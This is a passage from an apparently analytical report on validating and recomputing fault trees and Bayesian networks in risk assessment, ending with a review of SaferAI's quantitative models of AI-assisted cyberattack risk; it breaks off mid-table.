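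The jury convicted Adams, but the Court of Appeal quashed the verdict in 1996 because the judge hadn't told jurors what to do if they didn't want to use Bayes' theorem. The court also objected that such methods draw a jury into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". At the retrial, jurors received a questionnaire to guide them through the calculation and convicted Adams again. A second appeal failed, but the court repeated its objection.

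The case is weak evidence against networks. The jurors had to choose the probabilities themselves and combine them by hand, whereas in a network the developer documents the probabilities and software combines them. Some of the judges' objections would still apply, since the Court of Appeal thought that jurors should weigh evidence by common sense, not by formula. But a regulator's staff, unlike jurors, can be trained over years, and many already work with probabilities.

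Dutch courts have also considered Bayesian analyses of whole criminal cases, including appeals in The Hague in 2015 and 's-Hertogenbosch in 2016. The expert in both cases assessed the evidence one piece at a time instead of building a network. This method is easier for a judge to follow, but it gives the right answer only if the strength assigned to each piece takes into account the pieces already considered.

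Common sense is not a safe alternative either. Korb and colleagues mention that people lose confidence in a "not guilty" verdict when they learn that the defendant was previously convicted of a similar crime. But the earlier conviction may be why the police suspected the defendant, in which case it explains away part of the suspicion.

### Which form suits which question

Fault trees are probably easier to follow for a reviewer who wants to know which combinations of failures lead to an accident. The gates have fixed meanings, and the cut sets list these combinations. The experiments on tables support this indirectly, as does the confusion over arrows in the study by Butz and colleagues.

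A network is probably the better tool for working out what to believe after a particular finding. Without help, people reason badly about common causes and competing causes, and the BARD experiments show large gains when software does the calculation. However, people can get the right answer from a network without understanding it, and the evidence that explanations help them understand consists mostly of people's own ratings of small networks.

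Neither fault trees nor Bayesian networks have a demonstrated advantage for checking whether a model's dependencies are right. None of the experiments described here gave readers the same system in both forms or asked them to find a mistake in someone else's model. A direct test would plant the same errors, such as a missing common cause or a misplaced probability, in a fault tree and a network of the same system, give each model to a separate group of equally trained reviewers, and count the errors each group found.

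## Validating an expert-built network when accidents are rare

A reviewer may follow every step of a network's calculations and still not know whether its probabilities are accurate. The usual test is to compare predictions with outcomes, as weather forecasters do every day, but there are rarely enough accidents to test an accident model this way. If experts supplied the probabilities, there may also be no data to re-examine.

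### What a clean record can show

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials and none ends in an accident. If the probability of an accident in each trial is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%, so the trials can't show that the probability is lower. To show this way that an aircraft meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, engineers would need three billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours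 a year, would take 1,000 years to log them.

The bound also applies only to trials like those in the test. In the misuse network, an ordinary attacker gets past both checks once in 400 attempts. A developer who staged 300 attempts with unskilled testers would have a 47% chance of seeing none succeed, and might then report a risk below 1% when the rate in service was 2%.

A clean record also doesn't help much in choosing between rival models. If the probability of an accident per trial is one in 10,000 under one model and one in 100,000 under another, the chance of 300 trials without an accident is 97% under the first and 99.7% under the second.

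Jackson and colleagues note that actuaries can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for such catastrophes in order to test a model would defeat its purpose.

### Seven kinds of validity

In *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013) ask how a modeller can validate a network without outcome data. They were working with customs service experts to model how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports. Modellers in this position often just ask the experts who built the network whether they agree with it, which Pitchforth and Mengersen consider necessary but not sufficient.

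The paper's framework has seven kinds of validity and comes mostly from psychometrics, because psychometricians have long had to validate measures of things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. The examples in the table are from the paper, and the last column gives a way for a wrong model to pass.

| Kind | What a reviewer does | Example | How a wrong model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
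| Nomological | Places the model within existing research | The airport model belongs with work on terminals, wayfinding and security | The research shares the mistake |
| Face | Asks experts whether the model looks right | Baggage delivery time affects the time spent collecting bags | The experts share the builders' belief |
| Content | Looks for missing or irrelevant factors and states | The states "above 12 people" and "below 12 people" leave out exactly 12 | Nobody has thought of the missing cause |
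| Concurrent | Compares part of the model with the same part of a related network | The airport's customer satisfaction model has some of the same nodes | One model copied the part from the other |
| Convergent | Compares it with a model of a similar system | Cargo passing through a seaport | Both builders started from the same template |
| Discriminant | Checks that it differs from models of other systems | Students' progress through school | Almost any model differs from a remote one |
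| Predictive | Compares its behaviour with data, cases or hypotheses | With no passengers, the probability that none are processed is 1 | It is right at the extremes and wrong in between |

Reviewers should check the structure, the states and the probabilities separately before they look at how the whole network behaves. The example in the last row is an extreme conditions test, which sets part of the model to a value where everyone knows the answer. It needs no data, and would have drawn attention to the odd "awful" column in the nuclear assessor's 1997 network.

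Pitchforth and Mengersen call face validity the weakest kind of validity, since experts seldom disagree with their own judgement. They recommend keeping some experts out of the elicitation and having only those experts review the finished model. If experts are scarce, the modeller can ask them to assess their own answers as a rival would. For discriminant validity they suggest a kind of Turing test, in which experts try to pick the real network from a set of plausible variants. This test, too, works best with experts who didn't help build the network. Even then, it shows only whether they recognise their colleagues' beliefs, which may be wrong.

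The misuse network shows the limits of these tests. Suppose again that the reviewers see only accounts the filter has flagged, so the true risk is 0.10, five times the network's 0.02. The network still fits the literature on layered defences, includes every factor on a sensible checklist, and looks much like a model of fraud screening. Experts who believe that every attempt reaches the reviewers will approve it. An extreme conditions test could expose the error, but only if someone on the review team sees the result. When the filter misses everything, the network gives misuse a 10% chance of success. A reviewer would know that the answer should be 100%, because no attempt would reach them.

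Pitchforth and Mengersen treat validity as having "additive strength", so confidence grows with each test the network passes. This works only if the tests can fail for different reasons. Suppose a wrong model has an even chance of passing each of seven tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all seven once in 128 times. If they all depend on one assumption shared by the experts, the literature and the comparison models, it passes all seven half the time. A fault tree has the same weakness when the inputs to an AND gate share a common cause.

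### What the framework has caught

The most informative application is medical. *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* (Hill, Joyner and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of 38 variables for judging whether a patient with low back pain has a serious condition such as cancer, infection or a fracture. The team could test only four of the seven kinds of validity, because the concurrent, convergent and discriminant tests need a comparable model and they found none. Someone modelling accidents in a new kind of system would probably also lack a comparable model.

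Five spinal specialists who had taken no part in the elicitation reviewed the diagram. Hill and colleagues also compared the network with published guidance and ran 19 patient cases, with variations, through it. The cases showed that the network identified fractures less well than most other conditions, and the specialists' review also pointed to problems with the fracture node. The comparison with guidance suggested further changes, including to two of the 11 judgement factors. These tests found faults that the builders had missed, but the patient cases and the comparison with guidance were not fully independent. Sixteen of the 19 cases came from one consensus paper, which also served as the published guidance for four of the conditions, so a mistake in that paper could have gone undetected in both.

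*What is an expert?* (Caley, O'Leary and colleagues, 2013) covered all seven kinds of validity and found few problems. Its network rates the expertise of taxonomists, the biologists who classify species. Three taxonomists helped to design the structure, and four others supplied the weights for the network's tables. These four also saw the structure while giving their weights, and because they raised "no concerns", it passed on five kinds of validity. However, they disagreed markedly about some of the weights.

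To test predictive validity, Caley and colleagues invented seven taxonomists at different career stages and checked that the network ranked them sensibly. One of them, the "world's best", scores 10 out of 10 on every input. Because the network's tables are weighted averages, this taxonomist ranks first whatever the weights are, so that part of the test cannot show whether the weights are right.

Checking only whether a network's effects run in the expected direction can be just as undemanding. In *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026), a language model filled in the tables of a network about customers' intention to use Ayurvedic care. The network was checked against 11 predictions from theories of health behaviour, such as that customers who see more barriers will be less inclined to use it, and seven held. The paper argues that random tables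 could not have produced this pattern. But if each prediction had an even chance of holding by luck, seven or more would hold about 27% of the time. The paper also explains the failures as sensible results, so it is unclear what outcome would have counted against the network.

A network of construction risks in Jordan had a more thorough check. According to *Assessing the impact of AI-enabled BIM digital twins on construction risks*, five senior experts who had not taken part in the elicitation reviewed the structure and the main tables. The modellers then added and removed a few weakly supported arrows, and the ranking of the risk factors stayed the same. They also tested how well the model fitted the original experts' own answers, but a good fit there shows only that the model reproduces what those experts said.

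Elsewhere, validation is often closer to the practice Pitchforth and Mengersen wanted to replace. *Systems Modelling of the Socio-Technical Aspects of Residential Electricity Use* cites their framework, but the research team validated its network only through its own consistency checks and workshops with industry partners. For a network of customer service at Queensland Rail, *Multifaceted Modelling of Complex Business Enterprises* reports that the company's experts found the results "as they expected". The experts would say the same of a network that merely repeated their opinions. The available software may be part of the reason. *BARD* (2020), a paper on a program for building networks in teams, observes that the common packages help modellers test a network against data but offer little for structured validation by experts.

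Modellers could get more from these tests by following *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks* (2013), which argues that an evaluation should look for problems on which a network fails rather than showcase the network. Barbaros Yet and colleagues, in *A framework to present Bayesian networks to domain experts and potential users*, propose recording the knowledge that supports a network, the knowledge that conflicts with it, and the relevant factors that the modeller left out. A reviewer could start with the omitted factors.

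### Testing the middle of the model

The events between a cause and an accident usually happen more often than the accident, so modellers can test predictions about them sooner. If only one successful misuse in 10,000 leads to serious harm, the misuse network gives a risk of two in a million per attempt. Confirming that figure would take 1.5 million trials without serious harm.

The miss rates are much easier to test. If testers stage 1,000 realistic attempts, about 100 should get past the filter. The network predicts that the review will miss 20 of those 100, while the tree with independent checks predicts 10. If the review did miss 20, the independent tree would be hard to defend, because under that tree a result that bad would occur in only about one in 500 such tests. If the reviewers saw only flagged accounts, ten attempts past the filter would be enough to reveal it, because the review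 would catch none of them, while the network predicts it would catch about eight.

These tests don't measure the last step, how often a successful misuse leads to serious harm. If one in 1,000 does, the risk is ten times the network's estimate, but every test of the filter and the review will still come out as predicted.

Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar partial validation for AI risk models, using randomised trials that developers and evaluators already run. In these "uplift" studies, novices attempt a hacking challenge with or without unrestricted access to an AI model. Modellers could compare the measured gain with their risk model's estimate, but should do so before using the trial to update that estimate. The trial would test only one part of the risk model, and couldn't show how often real attackers try or whether success in a challenge carries over to a defended company.

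Incident reports are another source of intermediate evidence. *Using occurrence data to map the elements* (MacKinnon et al., 2022) describes a model of ship collisions in congested waterways, adapted from risk modelling in fields such as aviation. The validation mapped incident data onto the model, and experts from outside the project then assessed the model's safety barriers. Mapping can reveal an incident that doesn't fit anywhere in the model, which is direct evidence of a missing cause, but it doesn't test the model's probabilities.

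Back-testing does test them. The modeller estimates the model from earlier years and compares its predictions with later years that played no part in the estimates. The builders of CATS had no years to spare, but suppose that a later version held back one year with 30 million flights. Going by the rates in CATS, the year would produce roughly these numbers:

| Event | Expected in the year | Unsurprising range |
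|---|---|---|
| Crack reported in a pressure cabin | 600 | 550 to 650 |
| Fatal accident of any kind | 17 | 9 to 25 |
| Crash after a pilot becomes disoriented | 1 | 0 to 3 |

One year of data would probably reveal a 10% error in the rate of cracks, provided that airlines' reporting habits stayed the same. It would reveal an error in the rate of disorientation crashes only if that error were several times larger than the rate itself. The back-test is therefore strongest for the events furthest from the accident.

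### The model or the system

Fault trees have a better reputation for validation, and they deserve it for equipment. If a pump fails to start once in a thousand demands, an operator with 100 such pumps, each tested monthly, will see about six failures in five years. If the true rate were three times higher, the operator would see about 18. Engineers can check many of a plant's basic events this way.

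The same records can't be used to check how the tree combines those events. Testing pumps one at a time doesn't show whether they fail independently. Human errors during an accident are even harder to check, because nobody can observe how operators behave in an emergency that hasn't happened. It may be impossible to test whether the tree is complete, since there are no records for a branch that nobody drew. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance the ways a system fails, which is more reasonable for a reactor than for an AI model that people use for almost anything. They report a concern from their workshop that models covering only some scenarios may in effect give a lower bound on the risk.

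Whether a system is modelled as a fault tree or a Bayesian network makes little difference to how well the model can be validated. If a pump's fault tree is converted into a network, the inputs stay the same and can be checked against the same maintenance records. A fault tree of AI misuse would have no such records. Chen analysed the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* with a fault tree for the logic and a network for the numbers, but a single accident can't validate the probabilities in either.

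Networks of systems with plenty of outcomes, however, can face ordinary tests. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020) evaluates medical networks by how well they predict, both on their training data and on data from elsewhere. *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa* describes three networks of the same subject, one built from expert opinion, one from data and one from both, each with its own validation. Data were available even for the airport network that prompted the seven-part framework, since Pitchforth, Wu and colleagues (2015) later analysed recorded processing times for international passengers in *Processing passengers efficiently*. Most of the difference in how well people can validate fault trees and networks therefore comes from the systems being modelled.

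A smaller difference does come from the form, because networks often contain variables that nobody records and whose values test results may not determine. Suppose that in the misuse network half of attackers are skilled instead of a fifth, and that each check misses 20% of skilled attackers' attempts instead of 30%, and none of the other attackers' attempts instead of 5%. In both versions, each check misses 10% of attempts and 2% get past both, so no number of ordinary test results could distinguish them. But if every attacker became skilled, perhaps because a new AI tool did the difficult parts for them, 9% of attempts would get past both checks in the original network and only 4% in the other.

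The fault tree with a beta factor avoids this problem because the test results determine all three of its inputs, but it can't answer the question about the new tool. A developer who wants to rely on the network's answer has to run the tests with people whose skill is known and record the miss rate for each skill group. The rule of three then applies to each group. If 30 of the 300 staged attempts come from skilled testers and the filter catches all 30, the developer can rule out a miss rate above about 10% for skilled attackers, but not one of 5%.

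## Whether a second party can recompute the result

Most accident probabilities can't be checked against accident records, but anyone with the full model can check whether the reported result follows from its inputs. In an independent recomputation, a second party recalculates the result from the model's documented contents, using different software where possible. This is the strictest check on a calculation because it can't be finished if the documentation is incomplete. A reader may not notice that a report omits a miss rate until they try to recompute the result.

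Recomputation can't show that the model is right. If the misuse network lacks the arrow from the filter to the review, every correct program will give 0.02 when the real risk is 0.10. How much the check can find depends on how much the two parties share:

| What the second party does | What this can reveal | What the parties still share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the developer's file in the developer's program | The reported result came from another version or other settings | The file and the program |
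| Loads the file into another program | Approximations and faults in the first program | The file |
| Rebuilds the model from the written report | Missing or misprinted inputs | The structure and the inputs |
| Builds its own model of the same system | Assumptions that a competent analyst might reject | Perhaps the data, the method and some beliefs |

The CATS consortium did the third of these when it rebuilt its fault trees as networks, though one team did both calculations.

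### Different answers for one tree

A fault tree with fixed inputs has one correct probability for its top event, but programs can compute different values for it. In *Can We Trust PSA?*, Epstein and Rauzy (2010) compared two calculations of a nuclear model with 181 accident sequences. (PSA is probabilistic safety assessment, also called probabilistic risk assessment.) One used minimal cut sets, as nearly all commercial programs then did. The other used binary decision diagrams, which split the calculation, one basic event at a time, into the case where the event happens and the case where it doesn't. The cases never overlap, so their probabilities add up exactly.

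The cut set method gave wrong results for "a significant proportion" of the sequences and, less often, ranked components incorrectly. Epstein and Rauzy warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single model, but they identify three approximations that could cause similar errors in other models.

The rare-event approximation, the usual method, estimates the probability of system failure by adding up the probabilities of the cut sets. In one example, a system fails if any three of its six parts fail, and each part fails with a probability of 0.1. The probabilities of the 20 cut sets add up to 0.02, which is about a quarter higher than the exact answer of 0.0159.

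Truncation makes the result too low, as in the three-train system whose 8,000 three-event cut sets all fell below the cutoff. In Epstein and Rauzy's example, a program keeps 1,000 cut sets and discards a million that are each 100 times less likely but together contribute ten times as much risk.

Success branches are the third source of error. Minimal cut sets contain only failures, so a program needs an extra rule for sequences in which a safeguard worked, and the rules vary between programs. In the misuse example with independent checks, the filter misses 0.10 of attempts and the review catches 0.90 of those, so the probability of this sequence is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. A program that ignores the review's success gives 0.10. Adding the 0.01 of attempts that get past both checks makes 0.11, which is more than the 0.10 that got past the filter. The error is small for a pump that fails once in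 a thousand demands, but it would be large for AI safeguards that fail one time in ten.

Two cut set programs that use the same cutoff can agree and both be wrong. A second program is a much better check if it uses a different method.

### Moving a fault tree between programs

In 2007, analysts from several countries launched Open-PSA, an initiative whose first product was a common file format for fault trees and event trees. They explained that a model built in one program couldn't simply be recalculated in another, because modellers relied on features specific to each program. They also said that looking at the gates and basic events of a large nuclear model reveals little about where its elements come from or why they are there. This weakens the claim that large trees are easy to read.

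The format has five layers: probabilities, fault trees, special rules such as common-cause groups, event trees, and results. The results layer can record the model's version, the calculation engine and the cutoff, so a second party can see what the first program discarded. But some programs handle only the first two layers. If the analyst entered the misuse tree's beta as a common-cause group, such a program would omit the beta and report 0.01 instead of 0.02.

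In *Validation of the Open PSA Model Exchange Format*, Epstein, Reinhart and Rauzy describe tests on a full model of Germany's Brunsbüttel nuclear plant. The project wrote translators for two widely used commercial programs, RiskSpectrum and CAFTA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a separate check with its own software. Epstein and colleagues call the results "completely successful", but estimate that they had achieved about 85% of their basic goal of having every program interpret a model in the same way, and they expected the rest to be harder. Software companies' support is also uneven. According to Ansys' *Exchange with 3rd Party FTA Tools*, the Open-PSA export in its safety analysis program is experimental, and users have to switch it on.

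### The regulator's own models

The NRC doesn't depend on exchange formats, because it has its own fault tree program, SAPHIRE, and its own models of US reactors, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. The SPAR models grew out of simplified event trees from the early 1980s. NRC analysts use them to judge the seriousness of inspection findings and incidents. One programme that relies on them looks for incidents that could have led to core damage, and it released its 2025 annual report in June 2026.

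The NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013) compares the SPAR models with the plant operators' own models. About 80% of the SPAR core damage frequencies were within a factor of two of the operators' figures. Most of the differences arose because the NRC used industry averages where operators used their own plant's records, and in some cases a few modelling assumptions accounted for a large difference. Agreement within a factor of two is fairly good for models that different people built with different data, though a difference that large would be alarming between two calculations of the same tree.

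In 2009, peer reviewers judged two of the SPAR models suitable for checking operators' assessments and prompting questions about them. This is probably the most useful thing a regulator's model can do, because someone has to explain any difference between the regulator's figure and the operator's.

The models are less independent than they could be. The NRC and the operator both use linked event trees and fault trees, so their models may share that method's blind spots. *Atomic Speedometers* (2015), a report on reactor risk calculations, notes that the NRC has put considerable effort into understanding the differences and, where appropriate, narrowing them. Correcting a mistake improves the NRC's model, but if the NRC narrows a gap by adopting the operator's assumption, later agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that the result is correct.

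Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because they don't have access to the SPAR models, which Idaho National Laboratory describes as "Official Use Only" in a plan for testing SAPHIRE. The infrastructure therefore helps the regulator's reviewers far more than it helps the public.

No regulator seems to maintain a comparable set of Bayesian networks.

### What a network file carries

Bayesian networks are commonly saved in XMLBIF, an open format that many programs can read, or in the formats of two commercial programs, HUGIN and GeNIe (GeNIe's is called XDSL). All three formats record the variables, their states, the arrows and the probability tables, which is all a second party needs to recalculate a network of yes-or-no variables like the one in the misuse example.

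| Content | XMLBIF | HUGIN format | XDSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables with a few fixed states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous variables | No | Normal distributions | Equations |
| Formula behind a table | No | Some formulas | Some, including noisy-OR |
| Source of each number | Only as free text | Only as free text | Only as free text |
| Reason for a missing arrow | No | No | No |

When a modeller exports a network from HUGIN or GeNIe to XMLBIF, the formulas become ordinary tables. The new file gives the same answers but no longer records the inputs that generated the rows. A modeller can cite a source in a comment, but programs don't check that it is there. None of these files has an entry for a missing arrow where a modeller could give the reason for leaving it out.

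Translation can also introduce errors. Suppose an analyst copies the misuse network by hand into a second program and enters the states of "skilled attacker" in the opposite order for both miss tables. Every row still adds up to 1, so the program gives no warning. The copy now assigns the 5% miss rate to skilled attackers and the 30% rate to others, and the probability that both checks miss becomes 0.0725 instead of 0.02. Comparing the two results would reveal the error.

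Published networks are becoming easier to obtain. Leonelli's *A Repository of Bayesian Networks from the Academic Literature* describes a free software package of networks from recent papers, with details of their variables. The package covers networks with fixed states and networks with normally distributed variables, so a model like CATS wouldn't fit.

### CATS and UNINET

Delft University of Technology developed the program UNINET for the CATS project because the project's model joins continuous variables through rank correlations. The Netherlands Ministry of Transport described UNINET as open source in 2009, but Koot, Mendoza-Lugo and colleagues (2023), in *PyBanshee version (1.0)*, call it a closed-source, proprietary package from LightTwist Software. The licence may have changed, or the ministry may have meant only that the program was free to download.

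It isn't clear whether anyone can still run CATS. UNINET continued after the project ended, but running CATS also requires the network file, the source database and maxiCATS, the program used to set up cases. The ministry's final report shows only an impression of the network's structure and refers readers to the software for the rest, so nobody could rebuild the model from the report alone.

Someone with all the inputs would still have to copy some of the software's rules to get the same result. If a user enters a value outside the permitted range, maxiCATS replaces it with the nearest permitted one. If two settings conflict, it uses the one closer to the accident in the network. The program reports such changes to the user, but an analyst who entered the same settings in software without those rules would get a different answer and not know why.

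Koot and colleagues have made recomputation more feasible. Their free program handles networks of the same general type, and it reproduced an 18-variable UNINET model of bridge columns to within random sampling error. CATS has almost 80 times as many nodes, and some of them get their values from formulas, which the functions that Koot and colleagues list don't cover. A reviewer could probably sample the other variables in their program and apply the formulas to each sample, if someone published the formulas, distributions and correlations.

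### Exact calculation and sampling

Exact inference adds up the probabilities of every combination of states consistent with the evidence. The misuse network has only a handful of these combinations. Programs save work in larger networks by handling groups of connected variables separately, but a group of 30 yes-or-no variables that can't be split has about a billion combinations. Tuffin's *Rare event simulation* notes that calculating a system's failure probability exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large system. Fault trees have the same problem, which is why their analysis uses cutoffs.

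Two exact programs should agree to the last few digits. Programs that use sampling, as UNINET does, instead draw many random cases and count how often the event happens. If the true probability is *p* and the program draws *n* cases, the typical error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the misuse network, 10,000 samples give about 0.02 with a standard error of 0.0014, so about 19 runs in 20 will land between 0.017 and 0.023. Rare events need far more samples:

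| Probability of the event | Samples for a 10% standard error | Chance that 10,000 samples contain no such event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4,900 | Practically zero |
| One in 10,000 | 1 million | 37% |
| One in a million | 100 million | 99% |

A reviewer who draws 10,000 samples from a model with a one-in-a-million risk will almost certainly get an estimate of zero, whether or not the developer's figure is right.

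Analysts can reduce the error by sampling fewer variables. If the program draws only the attacker's skill and then calculates the chance that both checks miss, each sample gives either 0.09 or 0.0025. The standard error with 10,000 samples falls to 0.00035, a quarter of what it was. Analysts can also use importance sampling, which draws the dangerous cases more often and gives each one less weight. The program could make half the attackers skilled instead of a fifth, then multiply the skilled cases by 0.4 and the others by 1.6. The reviewer then has to check these weights as well as the model.

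Fault trees can guide this kind of sampling. *Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) uses cut sets to steer simulations of industrial systems that change over time, including a realistic nuclear one, for which plain sampling takes too much computation.

### Recomputing a network step by step

A reviewer should begin with the developer's own program and change one thing at a time, so that any mismatch is easier to trace. The tolerances below are suggestions, since network modellers have no agreed standard.

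| Step | What the developer supplies | Agreement to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the main result in the developer's program | Model file, software version, settings, evidence entered and, for sampling, the random seed | Every printed digit |
| 2. Refill the generated tables | Formulas, experts' inputs and any scripts | Every entry, to the precision of the file |
| 3. Load the model into a program that uses another method | An open-format copy and a plain list of variables, states, arrows and tables | The same structure and the same entries |
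| 4. Calculate the probability of every variable without evidence | The developer's own list of these | Six significant digits if both programs are exact; otherwise four standard errors |
| 5. Repeat with evidence, including extreme cases | Test cases and their results | As in step 4 |

In step 1, the same seed makes the program draw the same random cases, so a matching result shows that the file and settings are complete but does not measure sampling error. The reviewer should then change the seed to see how much the result changes.

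Step 4 helps to locate a fault. If the two programs agree on "filter misses" but not on "review misses", the error lies in the review's table or its parents. The allowance is four standard errors because, with the more usual two, about 70 of the 1,400 variables in a model like CATS would fail by chance. If both programs use sampling, the reviewer has to combine their standard errors. Two runs of 10,000 samples on the misuse network can easily differ by 0.004.

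The sampling error must also be small compared with the distance to the decision limit. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.03, a standard error of 0.0014 is good enough for a result of 0.02 but not for one of 0.029. If the recomputed result still differs from the original, the reviewer should record the cause, even if it is harmless.

The same steps work for a fault tree. In step 4, the second party would compare the developer's cut set total with an exact calculation or, if the tree is too large for that, with a total calculated at a much lower cutoff.

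Fault trees have better infrastructure for recomputation, mostly because the NRC has spent decades developing its own models and software and training analysts. Their advantage in file formats is smaller, because the Open-PSA format is still incomplete and some programs support it only tentatively. A second party can probably recompute a Bayesian network with a few dozen variables, each with a few states, more easily than a full plant model, because several programs can solve the network exactly from one small file.

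Bayesian networks could catch up with fault trees on file formats and software within a few years. A format that included formulas, continuous variables and sources would modestly extend what HUGIN and GeNIe already store, and Koot and colleagues have shown that a small team can write a second program for an unusual type of network. Regulators would need much longer to build their own models. The NRC took more than 20 years to get from simplified event trees to SPAR models that peer reviewers accepted as a check on operators, even though reactor designs change slowly.

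## How published frontier AI risk networks are built

Recomputing a risk estimate for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, requires a published model. In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published results from nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and a reviewer can check many of its numbers. A month later, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a network for judging when the risk from such attacks becomes intolerable, but that network is still mostly a plan.

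### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cyberattacks. The analysts:

1. choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack;
2. break each scenario down into factors that they can estimate separately;
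3. estimate the factors for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers no real help;
4. choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that stand in for an AI system's abilities;
5. ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score;
6. fit probability distributions to the answers and draw random samples from them to estimate the total risk.

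The total comes from one multiplication:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. To estimate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues break each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. Their most fully documented scenario is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company by a criminal group of about ten people. These are its main steps and their baseline probabilities:

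| Step | What the group has to do | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Break in through a flaw in an internet-facing program | 0.60 |
| Execution | Run its own code | 0.50 |
| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's powers | 0.70 |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 0.65 |
| Impact | Encrypt the company's data | 0.80 |
| Financial theft | Get the company to pay | about 0.30 |

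The product is 0.033, so about one attempt in 30 ends in a payment. Murray and colleagues didn't ask experts about steps with a baseline of 85% or more, and any such steps would lower the product slightly.

A fault tree could represent the same calculation, with the six steps under one AND gate forming a single minimal cut set. The network adds a node for the benchmark score, with arrows to the factors. This node is a common cause, because a more capable AI system can raise several factors at once.

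Murray and colleagues considered attack trees, the security equivalent of fault trees, but rejected them because a detailed tree would describe one particular computer network, little data exists at that level, and experts would have to supply too many numbers. These objections are to the amount of detail, so they would apply equally to a Bayesian network of the same size.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

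The models use two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Each factor depends on one of the two, even where the match is poor. For example, neither tests the ability to deceive people, although several attacks start with a phishing email.

The benchmark node's state is the hardest task the AI system can solve, and the experts assume the system can also solve every easier task. For Cybench, Murray and colleagues rank the tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has no such measure, so they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check a sample.

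Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the analysts need a rule for placing them on this scale. The best system on BountyBench that Murray and colleagues knew of, OpenAI's Codex with the o3-high model, had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th brings the total to 120, so the analysts credit the system with tasks 1 to 14. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

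The human experts had judged only five BountyBench tasks, so Murray and colleagues had to choose the hardest of those five that fell within the first 14. They chose a flaw in a program called LibreChat. The flaw is ranked 13th in their text but 16th in their table of selected tasks, possibly because the full list contains several LibreChat flaws. If the table is right, they should have chosen a much easier task, ranked 3rd, and the human experts' estimate of the risk from current AI is probably too high.

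The baseline has a similar problem. It is supposed to describe a world where AI can't solve even the easiest task. Murray and colleagues support this by noting that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, but that is still five of 40 tasks. Most of their attack data are older, though some come from 2024 and 2025. If criminals were already getting useful help from AI, the baseline includes some of that help, and the models understate the increase in risk.

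### Nine people and five personas

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked only on the ransomware model described above. For each factor and each of five benchmark tasks, an expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. Each expert gave 50 such sets of estimates. They followed the IDEA protocol, with an online workshop between the two rounds of estimates.

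Covering all nine scenarios this way would have taken thousands of estimates, so the analysts also used simulated experts. They asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for estimates in the role of each of five cybersecurity professionals, such as a malware analyst and a defensive specialist. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In the scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, such differences could make the human estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another and, contrary to their instructions, sometimes gave a harder task a smaller effect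 than an easier one.

Their low estimates may partly come from the prompts. The published description of the defensive specialist lists "Conservative estimates on attacker capabilities" as a bias, and another role, headed "security software developer" but described as a compliance officer, is "risk-averse". All five roles also use the same language model, so they probably share its mistakes, and a reviewer shouldn't treat their answers as five independent opinions.

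The human estimates have weaknesses too. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, which would mean that AI hinders attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty. With so few experts, one can dominate the average. If eight experts expected risk to triple and the ninth expected it to rise a hundredfold, the average would be about a fourteenfold increase. The average of the actual human estimates lies above the range that contains the middle half of them, which is a sign of this kind of skew.

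### One number traced to its source

The baseline number of attackers in the ransomware model is 10. Murray and colleagues print the whole derivation. It starts from the affiliates, criminal groups that rent ransomware from its operators, and narrows them down:

| Who remains | Calculation | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | 3 × 150 + 5 × 50 | 700 | One operator, LockBit, had 193 at its peak; the other figures are assumptions |
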